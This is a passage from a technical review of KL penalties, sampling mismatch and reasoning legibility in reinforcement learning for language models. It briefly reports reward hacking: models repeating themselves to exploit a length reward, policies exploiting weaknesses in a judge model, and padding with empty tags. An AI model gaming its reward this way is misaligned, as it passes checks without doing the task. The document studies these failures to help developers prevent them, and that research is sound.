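At a temperature of 0.5, the KL penalty becomes a bonus. The policy has shifted probability to the less likely token, but the sampler draws that token too rarely for the KL estimate to reflect much of the shift.

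Scoring the policy at the sampling temperature removes the bonus, but the KL then depends on the temperature at which the program scores the reference model. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, the divergence is 0.015 nats if the program scores the reference model at temperature 1 and 0.263 nats if it scores it at 0.5. With the same β, the second penalty would be about 18 times the first.

Sampling and scoring at a temperature of 1.0 avoids this choice, and Reflection AI does so even though it truncates the sampling distribution. Ziegler and colleagues used a lower temperature, but they built it into both the policy and the reference model before training, so it caused no mismatch between sampling and scoring.

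### Raw and processed log-probabilities

Training systems usually generate rollouts with an inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with separate software. An engine can report a token's raw log-probability, which comes from the model's original logits, or a processed one, which also reflects temperature, truncation and other sampling rules. In the four-token example, token A has a raw probability of 0.34 and a processed probability of 0.567.

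Mixing the two distorts the update. If the engine returns 0.567 and the trainer computes 0.34, the ratio of new to old probability is 0.6 before any training update. With a typical clip range of 0.8 to 1.2, PPO's clipping then removes the gradient from every allowed token with a negative advantage at that position. If the engine returns 0.34 and the trainer applies the mask, the ratio is 1.67, and clipping removes the gradient from tokens with a positive advantage instead, so the policy learns only from those with a negative advantage.

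Li and colleagues recommend that the sampler report the distribution it drew each token from. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) likewise specifies that the recorded probabilities account for all sampling transformations and rescaling, which would include blocking the end token. The sampler should pass token IDs to the trainer rather than text, because retokenizing the text can produce a different sequence.

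The trainer can also recompute the old probabilities itself. The ratio then starts at 1, but the calculation no longer shows any difference between the trainer and the engine. *Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports an ablation in which recomputing slightly reduced performance.

### Numerical mismatch between inference and training software

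Even with the same weights and sampling settings, the programs used for rollouts and training can give a token different probabilities. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to differences in low-level code, numerical precision and the order in which the programs add numbers. The average difference is small, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found differences of up to 1.0 for extreme tokens, and positions where the programs disagreed about the most likely token.

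Reflection AI measured the KL between Beam's sampling and training policies. It was 0.000087 nats per token just after a restart, when the sampler and trainer used the same weights. The median over the run was 0.00022, and sampled tokens were on average five policy versions old. Over 5,000 tokens, these figures add up to about 0.4 and 1.1 nats.

The mismatch also affects the KL penalty if the program takes the policy's log-probabilities from the inference engine and the reference model's from the trainer. The average k1 then includes the KL between the sampler and the training policy, as if it were drift from the reference model. Computing both sets of log-probabilities in the trainer removes this extra term.

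Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and a small numerical difference can also change which ones they use. DeepSeek records which parameters were used during sampling and uses the same ones in training, which *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes as crucial for stability. Reflection AI does the same.

Most corrections for the remaining mismatch use the ratio of the trainer's probability for a token to the sampler's. *QaRL* (2026) describes truncated importance sampling, which caps this ratio when weighting the update, and masked importance sampling, which rejects samples whose ratio is too large.

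Li and colleagues tested corrections on an arithmetic puzzle with two Qwen3 models, which they trained for 40 steps. One sampler used 8-bit arithmetic, which adds numerical error, while another kept the initial weights throughout. They also tested score centering, which subtracts the sampler's average ∇log π_θ at each position and so removes the effect of an advantage shared by all tokens. Test accuracy for the 0.6-billion-parameter model was:

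| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Outdated sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

The untrained model scored 8.2%, and training without either mismatch reached 46.5%. The test had only 64 problems, with eight attempts at each, so the small differences in the 8-bit column mean little. The gap between the columns is much larger, because outdated weights lowered scores more than 8-bit arithmetic did, and no correction fully recovered the loss.

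Li and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which errors from outdated rollouts move the policy further from the sampler, making the next errors larger. The numerical mismatch stayed roughly constant in their runs. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead describes the mismatch as growing with the training dynamics, and reports that a learning-rate schedule triggered by a surge in response length suppresses it. Li and colleagues deliberately used short runs that had not collapsed, so they may have missed later growth in the mismatch.

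They also found collapses that a KL measured on the sampler's text did not detect. The current policy can behave normally when continuing text from an older policy but fail when continuing its own. To catch this, a developer has to generate new samples with the current weights.

### Masking strongly off-policy responses

DeepSeek also drops the reward term for a response if its advantage is negative and

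(1/T) · Σ_t log[π_old(y_t)/π_θ(y_t)] > δ,

where T is the number of tokens and π_old is the probability that the inference engine returned. The average therefore covers both outdated weights and numerical mismatch. DeepSeek's reasoning is that a model learns most from its own mistakes, while mistakes it would no longer make can mislead it. PPO's clip already ignores a token with a negative advantage once its probability has fallen far enough. The sequence mask also removes the other tokens in the response, but the KL term still applies to all of them.

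*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports better stability in some otherwise unstable situations. It gives no value for δ, but Hugging Face suggests starting at 0.5. At that threshold, the old policy is on average 1.65 times as likely as the current one to generate each token. A threshold of 0.5 is loose, at more than 2,000 times Beam's median KL per token.

Averaging can also hide a few extreme tokens in a long response. Suppose the trainer assigns one token in a 5,000-token response a probability a million times lower than the sampler did. The average log-ratio is only 0.003, so DeepSeek's rule keeps the response. The rule in *P1-VL* (2026), which rejects a response if the geometric mean of its importance weights is too high, would also keep it. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) would reject it, because it drops a response if any token's ratio of trainer to sampler probability is below 0.00001. But longer responses are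 more likely to contain such a token, so a single-token rule is likely to remove more long responses than short ones.

*Dr. Kernel* (2026) trained models to write GPU code over several turns and found that rejecting mismatched samples made entropy, perplexity and gradient size more stable. These metrics track training stability, and stable training can still produce unreadable text.

### Checks before a run

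A developer can find most of these faults with a small batch before training begins:

1. Set every sampling option explicitly and log the values that the engine actually uses.
2. Compare the engine's and the trainer's log-probabilities for the same tokens and weights. Small random differences are normal, but ratios that are consistently above or below 1 suggest a mix of raw and processed values. If the program uses masks, check that each one contains the sampled token.
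3. Compute the KL from the reference model while the policy is still an exact copy of it. If the trainer scores both in the same way, every log-ratio should be almost exactly zero.
4. Divide the policy's logits by 2 and repeat the measurement with new rollouts. This flattens the distribution, so the true KL is positive. A clearly negative k1 average means that flattening would earn a bonus, which the previous check cannot reveal because the two models are identical.
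5. Read samples generated with the training settings, with the deployment settings and from the full distribution, and repeat this at checkpoints during the run. Gibberish that appears only under full sampling indicates damage among tokens that the other settings exclude. Loops that appear only at deployment often come from a lower temperature, which makes it harder for the model to leave a likely continuation.

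## Why many reasoning recipes drop the KL term

Many recipes for training reasoning models set β to zero. Their developers argue that answer-checking programs are harder to exploit than reward models, that good reasoning may look very different from the reference model's text, and that running the reference model takes memory and time. Models trained without the penalty were more accurate in several experiments, but some runs without it collapsed, especially when the rollouts came from older policies.

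### Checking answers instead of predicting preferences

A reward model learns from text generated by the reference model or a similar one, so its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from that text. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a rule-based checker avoids this problem, "eliminating the concerns of distributional shift". The checker compares the final answer with a known one, so its result is equally valid however unusual the rest of the response is. The paper's recipe, Dr. GRPO, therefore has no KL term.

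Developers get a reliable checker partly by choosing or rewriting problems to suit it. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used a language model to rewrite problems so that every answer is an integer. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the answer to the new problem is a + b + c. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) left out proofs and multiple-choice questions because its rules could not evaluate them well.

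Rule-based checking is more difficult on harder problems. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes training a trillion-parameter model, at first with rule-based matching. Later problems had answers with several valid forms, so the team switched to a language model that judged each response against the correct answer. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to check proofs, also with a language model as judge, and used no KL penalty. The argument from rule-based checking does not cover these cases, because a policy can learn to exploit weaknesses in the judge.

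Even a perfect answer checker doesn't measure how readable the reasoning is. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the reference model is correct with probability p. The optimal policy is then the reference model with the probability of every correct response multiplied by the same factor, exp(1/β), and all probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. At p = 1% and β = 0.05, this policy is wrong about twice in ten million attempts, and its KL divergence from the reference model is close to −log p, or 4.6 nats.

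At any β above zero, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among correct responses. If the reference model is a billion times more likely to reach the answer in clear prose than in gibberish, so is the optimal policy. At β = 0, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, whatever its reasoning looks like. The text then depends on where training starts and which changes it happens to reinforce.

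Developers worry about the penalty because training can cause far more divergence than the 4.6 nats needed in theory. A policy could become perfect with so little divergence by writing only the correct responses that the reference model might have written, but a neural network cannot look these up. It has to learn general habits, such as working at greater length and checking its steps, which change the text on every prompt. At 0.02 nats per token, a response at DAPO's limit of 20,480 tokens diverges by about 410 nats. If the reward subtracts the total divergence times β = 0.001, the penalty is 0.41, a large part of the reward for a correct answer.

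### Memory, speed and exploration

The KL term requires a reference model, usually a second copy of the model being trained. At two bytes per parameter, this copy takes 64 GB for a 32-billion-parameter model and 2 TB for a trillion-parameter model. The reference model must also run a forward pass on every rollout. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so this adds about a third to the computation needed to learn from a rollout. The effect on total training time is smaller, because generating the rollouts also takes time.

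Hu and colleagues report that KL terms slowed training and used resources that could have gone to optimising the reward. They add that removing the terms "reduces hyperparameter tuning burden and implementation complexity". This is an advantage because the penalty can be implemented wrongly in many ways. With β = 0, restricted sampling cannot produce a KL bonus, and using k3 in the reward cannot cause collapse.

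The third reason is freedom to explore. According to *DAPO*, a model that learns long reasoning can move far from its starting point, so "this restriction is not necessary". The large drift explains why a penalty would get in the way but does not show that removing it is harmless. The paper's ablation does not settle this either. Five changes raise a GRPO baseline from 30% to 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but none of them is the removal of the KL term. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that a policy without the term may drift into incoherent or irrelevant text, though it presents this as a risk, not an experimental result.

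Tang and colleagues drop the KL term only partway through training. They keep it in the first stage, while the base model learns to reason. They then fine-tune the original base model on short, correct responses from that stage and continue reinforcement learning without the penalty (β = 0), because it would "unnecessarily restrict further exploration" from such a strong starting point.

### Recipes with and without the term

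The table also includes a small experiment, *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), and INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on computers that many contributors supplied. The settings for INTELLECT-2 and the clip range for DeepSeek-R1 come from Hugging Face's *Paper Index*. The clip column gives the range for the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one.

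| Recipe | β | Reward | Clip range | Other restraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | 0 | Answer matching | 0.8 to 1.28 | Length penalty |
| Dr. GRPO | 0 | Answer matching | – | Short run, no division by response length |
| *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | 0 | Answer matching | 0.8 to 1.2 | One policy update per set of rollouts |
| *AdvancedMathBench*, proof checker | 0 | Language-model judge | 0.8 to 1.28 | Second clip at 2 |
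| *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* | 0 | Verifier | 0.8 to 1.2 | Supervised fine-tuning first, in its main comparison |
| *Ring-Zero*, first stage | 0.0001 | Correctness and format | Up to 5 | Reference reset every 400 steps |
| *Ring-Zero*, later stages | 0 | Correctness and format | Up to 5 | Fine-tuning on short correct responses first |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.001 | Correctness, format and language | Up to 11 | Fine-tuning on readable reasoning first |
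| INTELLECT-2 | 0.001 | – | 0.8 to 1.2 | Second clip at 4 |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Varies by domain | Rules for reasoning, a reward model for general tasks | – | Length and language rewards, saved sampling masks |

The recipes that keep the KL term use small coefficients, so they differ less from the recipes that drop it than a yes-or-no comparison suggests. Some training software also leaves the term out. Hugging Face also gives β = 0 in its TRL configurations for three other methods, GSPO, GMPO and Lite PPO, and Shah and colleagues note that another library, Prime-RL, seems to have removed its KL loss. It is safer to set β explicitly whether the recipe keeps the term or drops it, since a library's default may differ from the recipe.

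### Experiments that favour no penalty

Hu and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, one without a KL term, one with the term in the loss and one with it in the reward. The version without the term had the highest average accuracy across two mathematics benchmarks and a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, and its responses grew the most in length. A Llama 3.1 model that they had first fine-tuned on reasoning examples also did best without a KL loss.

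Shah and colleagues reached a similar result on CodeIO, a task in which the model predicts a program's output from its input, or its input from its output, without running the code. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 15,000 generated problems, and the run without a KL penalty did best on the test set. The other runs used β = 0.1, 100 times DeepSeek-R1's coefficient, so the experiment does not show whether a weak penalty would also have lowered accuracy. In their main experiments on mathematics, accuracy fell steadily as β rose from 0.05 to 1.

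*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the best strength for the KL penalty differs between domains, and that in some, including mathematics, a weak penalty or none can improve performance. This fits the argument about checkers, because a mathematical answer is easy to verify, whereas DeepSeek scores general tasks with a reward model that the policy could exploit. The paper does not offer this explanation.

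A stronger penalty can coincide with worse text. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared β = 0.001 with β = 0.04 in GRPO. Scores were slightly better with β = 0.001 in three of four task groups, such as 56.3 against 53.9 in classification. With β = 0.04, response length rose abruptly for about 200 steps, and the responses were often nonsensical before the model recovered. The experiment does not identify the cause, but one possibility is the gradient of k3, GRPO's usual KL term in the loss, which can be extremely large for a token whose probability under the policy has fallen close to zero.

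### Experiments in which the penalty prevented collapse

Large training runs often save time by generating rollouts while the policy is still learning from earlier ones, so the rollouts come from an older policy. In Shah and colleagues' tests with delayed rollouts, training was unstable without a KL term, but adding k1 to the reward or k3 to the loss kept it stable. Citing earlier work, they add that regularly resetting the reference policy can close the performance gap between runs with and without the penalty.

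Tang and colleagues tested the KL penalty on a 104-billion-parameter version of their model. Without it, the difference between the training and inference software's log-probabilities kept growing, entropy collapsed, and the reward eventually crashed. With it, the difference stayed small and the reward rose steadily. The coefficient in their main recipe is only 0.0001, so a weak penalty may be enough to stabilise training.

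Their training method probably made the KL penalty more important. Standard PPO clipping stops reinforcing a token once its probability rises far enough, but their method continues to reinforce it and limits only the weight of each update. They chose it because a base model rarely writes step-by-step reasoning, so training has to amplify improbable tokens. In a comparison of four algorithms, the ones that most amplified such tokens learned fastest and were the least stable.

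These results are consistent with those of Hu and colleagues, who generated new rollouts for every policy update. With old rollouts or numerical mismatch, the policy learns from text sampled with probabilities that differ from its own. A KL penalty slows the policy's movement, which may keep this difference small. Fresh rollouts remove most of the difference directly but make training slower.

Rollout age alone does not determine whether a run needs a KL penalty. *DAPO* trained successfully without one, using standard clipping and making 16 updates per set of rollouts. The largest model in *Ring-Zero* also trained stably without the penalty (β = 0) in the later stages. Its accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 88.1% after fine-tuning to 92.5% after the first of these stages. *Ring-Zero* had no matching run with a penalty, so the gain may not come from removing it.

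### How clipping limits drift

Even without a KL term, PPO's clipping limits how fast the policy can change. With the usual clip range of 0.8 to 1.2, a token with a positive advantage stops being reinforced once its probability is 20% higher than when the rollouts were generated. *DAPO* gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.01, which can rise to about 0.012, and one at 0.9, whose nominal limit of 1.08 has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 1.

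Clipping therefore mainly restrains improbable tokens, including nonsense. The limit applies to each set of rollouts, however, and the next set starts from the new probability. If every set raised a token by the full amount, a nonsense token could go from one in a million to one half after:

- 72 sets of rollouts with an upper limit of 1.2;
- 54 sets with DAPO's limit of 1.28;
- 6 sets with DeepSeek-R1's limit of 11.

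Most training runs are much longer than this. Clipping slows the rise in a rewarded nonsense token's probability but, unlike a KL penalty, never pulls it back down. It also restricts useful and harmful rare tokens alike. *DAPO* raised the upper clipping limit to 1.28 because a smaller limit held back unusual but useful tokens, and this change loosens the limit on nonsense tokens by the same amount.

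In some recipes, clipping has no effect on the policy. Hu and colleagues make exactly one policy update per set of rollouts, so the new and old policies are identical when they compute the update, and every ratio is 1, apart from numerical error. Their clip range of 0.8 to 1.2 therefore never applies, and the learning rate and the number of updates limit drift instead.

The second clip in *AdvancedMathBench* and INTELLECT-2 applies when a token in a low-scoring response has become more than two or four times as likely as before. Ordinary clipping would allow a very large correction in this case, and the second clip removes that correction. This protects training from sudden jumps, but the update then does nothing to lower the token's probability.

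### Learning rate and run length

The Adam optimiser, which most of these recipes use, rescales gradients so that each parameter moves by roughly the learning rate or less in one update. Hu and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model for 1,200 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so no parameter could move by much more than 0.0012 in total.

Small parameter changes can still alter the text considerably. Suppose the last layer computes a token's score by summing 4,000 weights, each multiplied by an input of size about 1. If every weight moved by 0.0012 in the direction that raises the score, the score would rise by 4.8 and the token's odds would become about 120 times higher. Changes in earlier layers could add to this. Many updates partly cancel, so the actual effect is usually much smaller. Lowering the learning rate to prevent gibberish also slows the learning of useful reasoning,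 because the learning rate restrains all changes equally.

The longer a run, the further a given learning rate can move the model from its starting point. Dr. GRPO's main run took 27 hours on eight GPUs, and Hu and colleagues report needing a tenth of the steps of DeepSeek's comparable run. A recipe that is stable without KL for 1,200 steps may not be stable for 10,000. Developers who extend a run can save checkpoints and occasionally measure their divergence from the original model, which does not require keeping a reference model in memory throughout training.

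GRPO also slows down as the policy improves, because without a KL term a prompt has no effect once all its rollouts earn the same reward. *DAPO* discards such prompts and samples others until the batch is full. This makes training more efficient, but each step then includes more prompts that can change the policy.

### Rewards and loss weights that act on the text

Some recipes use the reward to target particular faults. *DAPO* found that excessively long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words, and it deducts from the reward of long responses. The deduction starts at 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to 1 at 20,480. *Ring-Zero* adds 1 to the reward if the reasoning and answer are inside the required tags. Hu and colleagues give no separate reward for format, but their checker reads the answer only from inside its tags, so a badly formatted response earns nothing.

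How a recipe averages its loss also affects long responses. GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, so a token in a 20,000-token response has a twentieth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token response. Liu, Chen and colleagues show that this favours long wrong answers over short wrong ones, and *DAPO* found that dividing by length did too little to discourage bad patterns in long responses. Both removed the division.

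Tang and colleagues found the opposite problem. They left out the division by length in their first stage to encourage longer reasoning, but responses became far too long and repetitive, so they restored it in the second stage. Both findings can be true because dividing by length weakens both the correction of long wrong responses and the reinforcement of long correct ones. Which effect is larger may depend on how many of the long responses are correct.

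A penalty on repeated phrases protects against loops more directly. Hugging Face describes one from *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, which added it after models learned to exploit a length-based reward by repeating themselves. In the example configuration, the penalty counts repeated three-word sequences and reaches 1 for a completely repetitive response. It would catch most loops, but not gibberish that never repeats or responses that switch between languages.

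## Whether reasoning becomes less readable without the KL term

Removing the KL term probably lets a model's wording drift further, but there is little evidence that this is the main cause of unreadable reasoning. In the closest controlled test, models trained without the term developed extreme preferences between equivalent phrasings, but the test used single sentences instead of reasoning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the best-known model with hard-to-read reasoning, was trained with a KL term. The gibberish in an influential report on its successor, R1, seems to have come more from faulty serving software than from training.

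### What a direct test would need

A direct test would train copies of one model on the same problems, changing only β, and repeat each run with several random seeds. Graders who did not know β would then score samples of the reasoning for language mixing, gibberish and how easy it is to follow. They would need to compare responses of similar length and accuracy, because removing the KL term often changes both. A 10,000-token response has more room for errors than a 2,000-token one, even if each sentence is just as clear.

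Experiments that remove the KL term usually measure accuracy rather than readability. In *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (2026), which trains models to choose among several ways of reasoning, removing the term raised average scores by 2.4 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to reason before translating, and set β to zero because the penalty restricted the range of response lengths the models explored. They also noticed that the language of the reasoning changed during training, but described this as an emergent pattern, not a fault.

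### Equivalent sentences with and without KL

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) varied the KL term while keeping the rest of training the same. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Three quarters of the descriptions had two correct sentences that differed by one token, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". A correct, properly formatted sentence earned a reward of 1, and the reward fell by λ for every token in the response. They tested λ at 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the KL coefficient β at 0 and 0.04, with three seeds for each combination.

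With any length penalty and no KL term, the model ended up using the shorter version almost all the time in every seed. For the two constructions with an optional "that", it used the shorter version more than 98% of the time. With the KL term, the preference for shorter versions grew more gradually as λ increased. People use both versions, and they tend to include "that" when the words after it are harder to predict. A model that always drops "that" no longer makes this adjustment.

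The runs with neither penalty give the clearest evidence about the KL term itself. Their reward favoured neither version, yet the share of shorter versions ranged from 0% to 100% across seeds. This fits the earlier point that at β = 0 every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, so chance decides which wording training reinforces. The drift need not make text harder to read, since some seeds moved towards the fuller version.

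The KL term also limited how far the new habit spread. Models trained with and without it both began to drop "that" in phrases they had not been trained on, such as "was sure (that) the door was locked". Only the models trained without it also began to prefer the shorter form of an unrelated construction, choosing "the old house's roof" over "the roof of the old house". Three other unrelated constructions did not show this effect, although the original model already chose the short version of one of them nearly every time.

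Clark and colleagues also derive how far a length penalty should shift the optimal policy. If two correct versions differ by Δ tokens, the log-odds of the shorter one rise by λΔ/β. This formula is for reverse KL, but their code puts k3 in the loss, which follows the gradient of forward KL at each position. If the original model uses both versions equally and p is the new share of the shorter one, the reward and the k3 term balance when

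λ · p(1 − p) = β · (p − 0.5).

The table gives the resulting share of the shorter version for a difference of one token, if training runs until the two balance.

| λ | β = 0.04, reverse KL | β = 0.04, k3 in the loss | β = 0.001, k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 56% | 56% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 68% | 67% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 84% | 99.5% |

The β of 0.04 in these runs is 40 times R1-Zero's coefficient. At R1-Zero's value, even the smallest length penalty would nearly eliminate the longer version. The difference between β = 0 and β = 0.04 therefore provides little evidence about recipes that use a very weak penalty.

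The experiment may also overstate how well the KL term protects against gibberish. This is because k3 in the loss pushes much harder to restore a phrase the policy has almost stopped using than to restrain a nonsense token it has started to favour. Clark and colleagues did not test how easily people could read the sentences, and dropping "that" is a much milder change than switching languages mid-argument.

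### Runs that collapsed without the KL term

Some developers removed the KL term and got degenerate text or a failed run. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compared KL coefficients of β = 0 and β = 0.005, using a reward based on the entropy of the model's own predictions instead of correct answers. Responses reached the maximum length without the KL term but stayed at about 1,170 tokens with it. A reward for low entropy may encourage this failure, because a model in an established repetition loop predicts each token with near certainty. Programs that check answers would not reward a loop in the same way.

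*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that removing the KL term easily led to collapse, whereas a β of only 0.0001 prevented it. The developers suggest that this may be specific to spatial questions about videos and images. They also found that some responses had nothing between the required reasoning tags. After they added a reward for length, some responses simply contained more empty tags.

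In other cases, something other than the KL term caused the gibberish. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* describes search-tool models that collapsed even with a KL penalty. It measured degraded language as the share of outputs with a perplexity above 50, which were typically garbled or repeated words. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to an average token probability of about one in fifty. After the developers made every response begin with the tag that opens the reasoning, 7.3% of outputs were still above the threshold. Rebalancing the advantages of the final step brought the share to zero.

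A perplexity threshold would miss text that keeps repeating the same phrase, because the repeated tokens are predictable. A comparison of runs with and without the KL term would therefore also need to count repeated phrases.

### Language mixing in a model trained with KL

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but that its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages despite a KL term with β = 0.001. This is evidence that a weak KL term is not enough to keep reasoning readable. Without a matching run at β = 0, it is unclear whether the term improved readability.

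For R1, DeepSeek kept the same coefficient and defined its additional reward for language consistency as follows:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning.

DeepSeek tested this reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that it had fine-tuned on reasoning from its larger models. Language consistency gradually fell during training without the reward but remained stable with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because people prefer reasoning in one language.

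The language reward can be far stronger than a small KL term because GRPO rescales rewards. Suppose all 16 rollouts for a prompt are correct, and one contains 2% foreign words while the others contain none. Its language reward is only 0.02 lower, but rescaling gives it an advantage of −3.9, the same as if half its words were foreign. A k3 term with β = 0.001 contributes at most 0.001 for each token that the policy overuses.

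The reward depends on how accurately a program identifies the language. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes a model called M-Thinker, which correctly answered a mathematics question in Thai but switched between English and Chinese throughout its reasoning. A language detector applied to the whole response still gave a probability of 0.9999995 that it was Thai. Counting the words in the target language, as DeepSeek does, should catch this kind of response, but it would still give the full reward to nonsense made of words from that language.

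Language mixing does not seem to be necessary for good reasoning. *Logic-RL* (2025) compared the answer rewards of responses with different features and found much lower rewards for those that mixed languages. This is a correlation, and difficult problems could cause both the mixing and the wrong answers. DeepSeek's experiment is better evidence because it changed the reward directly, and keeping the model to one language reduced performance only slightly. DeepSeek later said that its saved sampling masks also helped preserve language consistency.

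### Why a KL term may fail to preserve readable reasoning

In theory, even a small β should protect readability when a program checks the answers. Suppose 5% of the reference model's responses mix languages, and these are correct 51% of the time, versus 50% for the rest. With the KL term, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among correct responses, so only 5.1% of its responses mix languages. Without the KL term, training can keep making mixed responses more common as long as they succeed more often.

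The theoretical result depends on the policy learning to answer correctly every time, in either style. Mixing languages then has no further advantage. During training, however, the policy still fails often. If half of the responses are correct, GRPO's standard deviation is 0.5, and a one-point difference in success becomes a difference of 0.02 in the average advantage. Suppose that a single token decides whether a response mixes languages, and that the success rates stay the same. With k3 in the loss, the share of mixed responses settles where

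0.02 · p(1 − p) = β · (p − 0.05).

This gives a share of about 9% at β = 0.04 and about 95% at β = 0.001. A weak penalty can therefore limit a habit that has no effect on accuracy, but not one that improves accuracy even slightly.

Resetting the reference model can make a temporary rise in language mixing permanent. Suppose the original reference model mixes languages in 5% of responses, and the policy's rate has risen to 20% when the developer makes it the new reference. The KL term then pulls the policy towards 20% instead of 5%. R1-Zero's training used such resets, and its original reference model had learned from both English and Chinese text.

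Resetting the reference model can also help if the policy has become more readable since the last reset. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* trains a model to reason in a new language by gradually raising the required share of that language. Late in training, when nearly all the reasoning has to be in the new language, the method resets the reference model and applies a KL penalty, which then discourages the policy from drifting away from that language. Removing both the resets and the penalty caused a large drop in performance, but the experiment did not separate their effects.

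Sampling temperature can matter as much as the KL term. In an informal set of experiments, researchers used GRPO to train small models distilled from R1, in some runs with a negative β, which rewards divergence. The models trained with a negative β often solved school mathematics problems in clear steps and then added long strings of random or repeated characters. At a sampling temperature of 0.3, however, models trained with β = −0.05 often stayed readable throughout. The experiments used values of β from −0.1 to 0.1 but did not include zero, so they don't show the effect of removing the penalty.

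The same researchers produced nonsense tokens within the reasoning by sampling at a temperature of 1.5 and adding an entropy bonus. On the school problems, lowering the temperature to 1.3 or removing the bonus largely prevented these tokens. Similarly, *DeepSeek-R1* reports lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 in the second stage of reinforcement learning because higher temperatures led to incoherent text there.

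### Jose's study of illegible reasoning and its re-run

Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) tested ten reasoning models and four other models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o scored the reasoning for illegibility. Every reasoning model except Anthropic's six Claude models sometimes produced illegible reasoning, although the final answers were always readable. In one response to a chemistry question, R1 wrote that "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2".

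Jose attributed the effect to reinforcement learning, mainly because DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model as R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote illegible text. Illegibility also increased towards the end of long responses and on harder questions. These comparisons are between different models, not between runs with and without a KL term. R1 and R1-Zero were both trained with a KL term, so even a sound result for them would not show that removing it causes gibberish.

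In 2026, another researcher repeated the R1 test with Jose's code, questions and grader, but ran the model through a different provider. Each test used 100 questions without their usual answer choices and collected three responses to each question.

| | Jose's provider | Other provider |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Responses scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
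| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No response from the other provider scored above 5, and the researcher found none that was truly illegible. The difference in accuracy was largest where Jose's results had been least readable. On questions where Jose's reasoning had an average score of 7 or more, 78% of his answers were wrong, compared with 48% from the other provider. Both companies appear to have run R1 at the same reduced precision, so precision alone probably does not explain the gap. DeepSeek's own service would have been the best comparison, but it no longer offers R1.

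Jose agreed that the re-run was convincing and that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He said he should have checked each provider's accuracy before using its output. He also acknowledged that the grader gave some high scores to reasoning that was readable but hard to follow. He still defends the finding that models make some use of illegible reasoning. He thinks the results for QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, may depend less on the provider, but he is not confident.

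The evidence that illegible reasoning is useful comes mainly from QwQ. Jose cut off its reasoning where it became illegible and made it answer immediately, and the number of wrong answers rose by 36%. But the cut also removed any readable steps that came later and gave the model less time to reason. When Jose sampled 100 responses to each question, legibility and correctness were almost uncorrelated (0.061 on average). QwQ may therefore need the later part of its reasoning but gain nothing from its illegibility.

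Faulty serving can look like an effect of training because each wrong token becomes part of the text the model continues from. Small errors can therefore build up over thousands of tokens, which would also make the end of a response less readable than the beginning. A quick accuracy check may not reveal the fault. In the R1 tests, the share of correct answers differed by 4 points, which is within the sampling error for 300 responses from each provider. The share of wrong answers differed by 11.5 points, which is harder to explain by chance.

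Developers comparing runs with and without the KL term can avoid this problem by serving all the checkpoints themselves with the same software and settings. They can also check that each model reaches its expected accuracy before anyone grades its text. The sampling settings also need to suit long reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 in its tests because greedy decoding produced more repetition.

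### Readable text and truthful reasoning

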